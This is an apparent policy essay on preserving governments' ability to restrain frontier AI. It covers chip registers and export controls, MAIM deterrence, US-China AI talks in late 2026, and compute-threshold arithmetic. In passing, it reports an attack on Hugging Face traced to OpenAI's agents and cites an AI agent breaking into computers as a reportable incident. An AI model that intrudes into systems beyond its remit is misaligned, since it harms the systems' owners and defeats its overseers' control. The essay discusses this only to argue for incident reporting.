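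The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in another respect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and peace holds as long as nobody attacks first, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival succeeds. Leaders who believe time is running out may strike on poor evidence, and the victim could be a nuclear power. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developer has copies of the model elsewhere.

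Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, so it is better to discuss in advance what would trigger it. That seems right, but it supports talks and inspections at least as much as threats.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes justify caution about using force, which can destroy equipment while depriving the attacker of its best source of information. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons effort in secret. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country.

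Deterrence would also weaken during a long pause if countries kept accumulating chips, because they would have more to gain by leaving the agreement. To deal with this, the AI Futures Project proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in an earlier plan, since a country that expects to lose its chips has less to gain by leaving. The group considers such a threat less important for domestic restraint, which it does not expect to last as long.

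### Changes that would make agreement harder

An agreement gets harder to reach with each additional country that can train a frontier model, because each one adds a relationship of distrust with every country already involved. Five countries have ten such relationships to manage. Scher and colleagues want a small governing council partly so that few parties have to agree to change the rules. That works while the United States and China are far ahead, but a third power with its own frontier companies would probably demand a veto too.

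Large data centres in third countries pose a problem sooner, because they require chips but not local expertise. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At full capacity, it could power about 3.6 million H100s, nearly a fifth of the estimated world stock in 2026. Washington has influence over such sites as long as American companies run them. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission, and a host that fell out with Washington might seize the chips.

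In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through overseas data centres. Licences also help officials track chips, which is useful for restraining AI development. But China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, so the rule may make cooperation with China harder.

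American influence over the chip supply depends on allies, since the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan make much of what the industry needs. If they stopped following American export policy, a violator could buy from them instead. Allies who no longer trusted American protection might also want frontier models of their own, much as some now consider acquiring nuclear weapons.

A war between the United States and China would do the most damage to governments' ability to restrain frontier AI. Inspectors would leave, and both governments would want the most capable military AI they could get. Fighting over Taiwan might stop most production of advanced chips, which would slow the growth of computing power everywhere. But both sides would still have millions of chips and a much stronger reason to use them without restraint.

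A crisis short of war could have the opposite effect. A frightening AI incident might make leaders more willing to accept inspectors, provided they already had a plan to turn to. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't reach their first agreement limiting strategic weapons until 1972.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

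By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly proposed slowing frontier development, though they had agreed to talk about its dangers. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was the first under that arrangement, but Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

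Later in September, after a summit in Washington between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that they did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

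Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. An AI agent that broke into computers in either country would probably qualify. The attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first, because OpenAI could not have warned anyone before it knew that its agents were responsible.

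Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described a slightly broader agenda on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests could later help them agree on what counts as dangerous, but exchanging methods does not give either side access to the other's laboratories.

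After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding included a way to verify compliance, and neither would slow the training of more capable models.

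China and the United States planned another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Neither government appears to have announced any results by early December.

American leaders still mostly describe AI as a race. Trump said he opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he added that people had to be careful. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Some members of Congress, including the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, want a pause, but an agreement with China would need the president's support.

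China speaks more favorably of international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their risk, but opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman again called for the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

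None of these proposals would cap training, and China's domestic policy points towards rapid adoption. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Beijing may want rules mainly to gain more influence over a technology in which American companies lead. It could accept limits later if it came to see AI as a threat to its own control, but there is little public evidence that it does yet.

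Other disputes could also disrupt the dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. China has suspended security talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel run by technical staff might survive a trade dispute if both governments agreed in advance to keep it open.

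## How the losses interact and what would preserve the option

A loss that is easy to undo can cause others that are hard to undo. If a trade dispute ended the AI talks between Washington and Beijing, the two governments could restart them later. In the meantime, chips would keep spreading and training methods would keep improving, and new talks would not reverse either.

Barnett rates each of his fifteen ways of losing the option by how hard it would be to reverse.

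| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Existing chips go untracked; new chips go untracked | States defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training ceiling | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody develops one; its weights get out; it runs autonomously | | |
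| Politics | | Society's dependence and public support for AI; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one author's judgement, and he attaches no probabilities to them. Their pattern is sensible, though, because discoveries and copied models remain available, chips and factories are expensive to track down, and leaders can change most political decisions.

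Barnett also charts which losses can cause or worsen others. One loss, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, can result directly from eight of the other fourteen. Refusal of inspections is almost as central, since one loss can cause it and seven others can worsen it. Some losses can worsen each other. Untracked chips do more damage when states refuse inspections, and a government that suspects its rival of hiding chips has less reason to let inspectors in.

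### Two chains of losses

Suppose a government keeps foreign inspectors out of its military bases and hides 20,000 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the world's stock, in one of them. In 100 days, these chips could do about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Suppose also that a catastrophically dangerous model would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, ten times as much as the largest runs of 2025. The hidden chips could do only about 1/72 of that, so the refusal would not immediately let the government train such a model. But if the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same chips would be enough after 3.9 years, or after 2.4 years if it falls sixfold each year.

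The government can change its mind, open the base and register the chips at any time before it trains the model. Opening the base after that achieves much less, because nobody can confirm that every copy of the model is gone.

Other governments could try to break this chain in several places. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, finding half the hidden chips would delay the run by about eight months, and finding nine-tenths would delay it by 2.1 years. Slowing algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year would delay it much longer, because the chips would then take 10.6 years to become sufficient. But that depends on the secretive state making little algorithmic progress of its own.

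Another chain could begin after the United States and China had agreed on MIRI's ceiling and on limits to research. A military crisis leads both to expel inspectors. Neither can confirm that the other has no classified research programme, so each lets its researchers resume improving training methods. Two years later, relations recover and the inspectors return.

At the threefold rate, any given capability by then takes a ninth of the compute it used to, so the two governments would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to get the same protection as before. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would have needed five years to pass the old ceiling but would pass the new one in under seven months. Officials would therefore have to register much smaller clusters, even though both governments had reversed every decision that led to the problem. If either government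 had also built a model that could do AI research, restoring the limits on human researchers would not be enough.

Barnett's "reversible" label is therefore a poor guide to priorities. A refusal of inspections deserves early attention because of what can happen while it lasts.

### Why nobody can name the point of no return

The first chain also shows why governments cannot simply set a maximum number of missing chips. On the same assumptions, training the dangerous model in 100 days would take about 1.4 million chips today. After three years, it would take 53,000 if compute needs fell threefold a year, but only 1,400 if they fell tenfold. If a tenth of the assumed compute were enough to train a dangerous model, those three-year numbers would be 5,300 and 140. Reasonable estimates of the tolerable number therefore differ by a factor of several hundred.

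Barnett adds that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or reliably measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. The AI Futures Project also warns that by the time people agree AI has fully automated software engineering, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because clearer signals may arrive too late.

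This reasoning has no natural stopping point, and a year without disaster wouldn't refute it. If the threshold might always be just ahead, the same argument could justify a register of chips, then a ban on powerful home computers, then the closure of every data centre.

A rough calculation suggests that an unknown threshold is a reason to avoid delay, but a limited one. Suppose preparation is worth 10 units in expectation, and the last useful moment to begin is equally likely to fall in any month of the next five years. Waiting six months then carries a 10% chance of missing it, which is an expected loss of 1 unit. Governments should begin now unless waiting would gain them more than that, perhaps by leading to a much better design. But closing every data centre for those six months might do 50 units of harm, far more than the expected loss from waiting.

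The objection is much stronger against people who treat the possible loss as infinite, since even a tiny chance of it then outweighs any drawback of preventing it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that argument in theory but doubt that it settles what governments should do. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible benefits could be just as large. They add that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing it.

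Barnett's argument therefore gives good support to measures that are cheap, slow to set up and easy to drop, but much weaker support to an immediate halt. Legislators could also put an end date on each measure and state what evidence would justify renewing it, so that the argument for acting early isn't used to keep a useless rule in force.

### What the measures would cost, and who would pay

Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, track what models can do, and talk to rivals. The table breaks these into more specific measures and adds the trials that the AI Futures Project wants.

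| Measure | Loss it guards against | Who mainly pays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Untracked chips | Chipmakers and their customers | A bill covering exports is close to passing |
| Cloud access in place of sales to small buyers | Chips spread among many owners | Universities and small firms | Proposed |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | New supply chains that nobody monitors | Equipment makers | In force, and a stricter bill is close to passing |
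| Research on chip monitoring | Monitoring that states can defeat | Taxpayers | Prototypes |
| Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection | Dangerous models that officials discover too late | Developers | Some state and EU laws; federal bills pending |
| Trials of pacing rules | Mistakes and delays when restraint begins | Developers | Proposed |
| Exchanging information with rivals | Refusal of inspections | Both states, in lost secrecy | Talks have begun |

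Chip tracking has made the most progress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three chip bills will probably become law.

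An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, which had been optional.

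The quality of the checks is now a bigger concern than their feasibility. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic" audits in place of location signals, and would give it up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that owners could move chips before an audit they expected. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent similar evasion. Commerce could largely solve both problems by choosing surprise audits and acting before the deadline. A full register would still need another law, because this one covers only exports.

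The licence rule that the Commerce Department introduced in November partly works against Barnett's plan for cloud access. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the rule can cover new shipments and also chips already in a data centre abroad, if the operator starts using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company. The rule may slow Chinese developers now, but a Chinese firm that can no longer rent chips has more reason to smuggle them, and smuggled chips are harder for officials to find than rented chips in a large foreign data centre.

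Controls on equipment have a clearer benefit and a larger cost. The Match Act, one of the three bills, would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China and then impose controls on foreign companies. An earlier version banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission. Eastland reports that ASML, a Dutch company, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. ASML would therefore bear much of the cost of an American policy that also depends on Dutch cooperation.

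Reporting requirements are much less burdensome. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Protecting whistleblowers also places little burden on companies, apart from some frivolous lawsuits and leaks. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs involve catastrophic risk. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect people who report a serious danger when no law has been broken, which matters because so few laws apply to the industry. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) wants mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate them. The Hugging Face attack supports this proposal, since OpenAI's own account is still the main source for much of what happened. Barnett mentions a more intrusive possibility, resident inspectors like those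 at American nuclear plants.

Trials of pacing rules would cost companies more. The AI Futures Project suggests a pilot in which each company devotes 5–20% of its compute to safety research that it publishes. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, that means 85,000 to 340,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $1.9–7.4 billion a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. The net cost would be smaller, though not trivial, because companies already do some safety research and would get useful results. Testing the audits without enforcing a minimum would cost far less and still show whether auditors can tell what the chips are doing.

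Barnett also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models are. Sharing the locations would reveal little beyond what satellite images show, though a full list would help anyone planning sabotage. Information about internal models is much more sensitive. A rival that received it could be reassured or could decide to speed up, so starting with locations seems safer.

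If governments act in time, these measures give them a better chance of stopping algorithmic progress and preventing a company from training a dangerous model. None of the measures does either directly, and Barnett's five nearly irreversible losses can still occur while officials prepare.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who both work at the Institute for Law & AI, use the term "radical optionality" for a related strategy. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

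- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and there is a real possibility of this within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them.
- Their military uses will make some government oversight inevitable.
- Building institutions that can provide it takes years.

Their proposals mostly concern what governments know and whom they employ. They want reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government evaluations of models, better security at AI companies, and much more effort to hire experts. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart. They also oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has decided on a federal approach.

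They also want legal definitions that officials can update quickly. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by letting officials update its threshold.

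This programme overlaps with Barnett's on reporting, whistleblowers and sharing information. But Winter and Bullock's main proposals don't include chip tracking, control of the supply chain or preparations for inspections between rivals, and Winter and Bullock consider an international ban on frontier development both unrealistic and a bad idea. Barnett says little about hiring or how to write adaptable laws. A government that followed only Winter and Bullock might have excellent experts but be too late to control the chips, while one that followed only Barnett might know where every chip was but lack the people and legal powers to use that knowledge well. The two sets of proposals are compatible, and governments that want to keep the option open need most of both.

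Barnett says his measures would impose "relatively small costs today". This seems right for registers and reporting, and even the proposed restrictions on chip sales to China would cost Nvidia little at first. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was already near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Barnett's claim is much less convincing for ASML, or for a university that could no longer buy its own chips. China might also retaliate. But the United States already restricts chipmaking equipment for military reasons, so keeping those controls for AI restraint as well adds little cost.

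Winter and Bullock claim that their policies would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, though they concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome than reports and that badly designed rules could do real damage. But they would shift much of the cost to taxpayers, since they want governments to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

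Like the argument from an unknown threshold, this one would justify almost any plausible programme, so it does not help a government choose between two of them. Political capital is limited, and a president who uses it on hiring rules may have less left for an agreement with China. Governments still have to estimate how much each measure would help.

The new authorities could also be misused, and Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise they won't be. He and Winter left out broader emergency powers for much the same reason that critics distrust executive discretion. This makes their programme safer but less complete, because better information does not give anyone the legal power to stop a training run. Political control could also weaken the expertise they want to build. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that, under a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026, the president can now remove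 members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

### How much preparation restraint needs

The AI Futures Project says the United States could, with "essentially no further preparation", require its companies to pace frontier development. Barnett warns that restraint could become infeasible without preparation. These claims don't contradict each other because they concern different kinds of restraint.

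The AI Futures Project describes a domestic rule that would gain about a year at most. The government would be dealing with a handful of known companies, so whistleblowers and heavy penalties might be enough to enforce a simple pause. The pause would still achieve most of its purpose even if a few thousand chips were missing abroad. Barnett is concerned with restraint that lasts for years and binds rival states. Over that time, better methods could make a few thousand missing chips enough to ruin the arrangement.

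The two largely agree on the international case. The AI Futures Project thinks that unprepared countries might have to shut down most of their chips temporarily, because they could not otherwise trust each other. It also wants governments to start today on limiting "dark compute", its term for chips outside an agreement's monitoring.

The domestic claim is more doubtful on legal grounds than on technical ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its proposals may need congressional approval, and existing law gives the president no clear power to stop training. A company's lawsuit could use up several months of a one-year pause. "No further preparation" also applies only to the crudest kind of restraint. Allocating shares of compute, limiting which models may do research and capping risk would all require trained auditors, which is why the group wants trials now.

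How much a government should prepare therefore depends on what it may want to do. If it wants a few months for companies to repair a security flaw, a clear statute and a list of the largest data centres might be enough. If it wants several years, it needs to have chip records, tested monitoring and a working relationship with China in place before the emergency.

A domestic pause could provide some of the time to build these checks, but it would use up some of the American lead. Suppose the United States has 12 months before China catches up, and engineers need all 12 to securely slow the connections between servers. The checks would then be ready just as the lead disappeared. If the engineers had done that work beforehand, negotiators could use the whole year.
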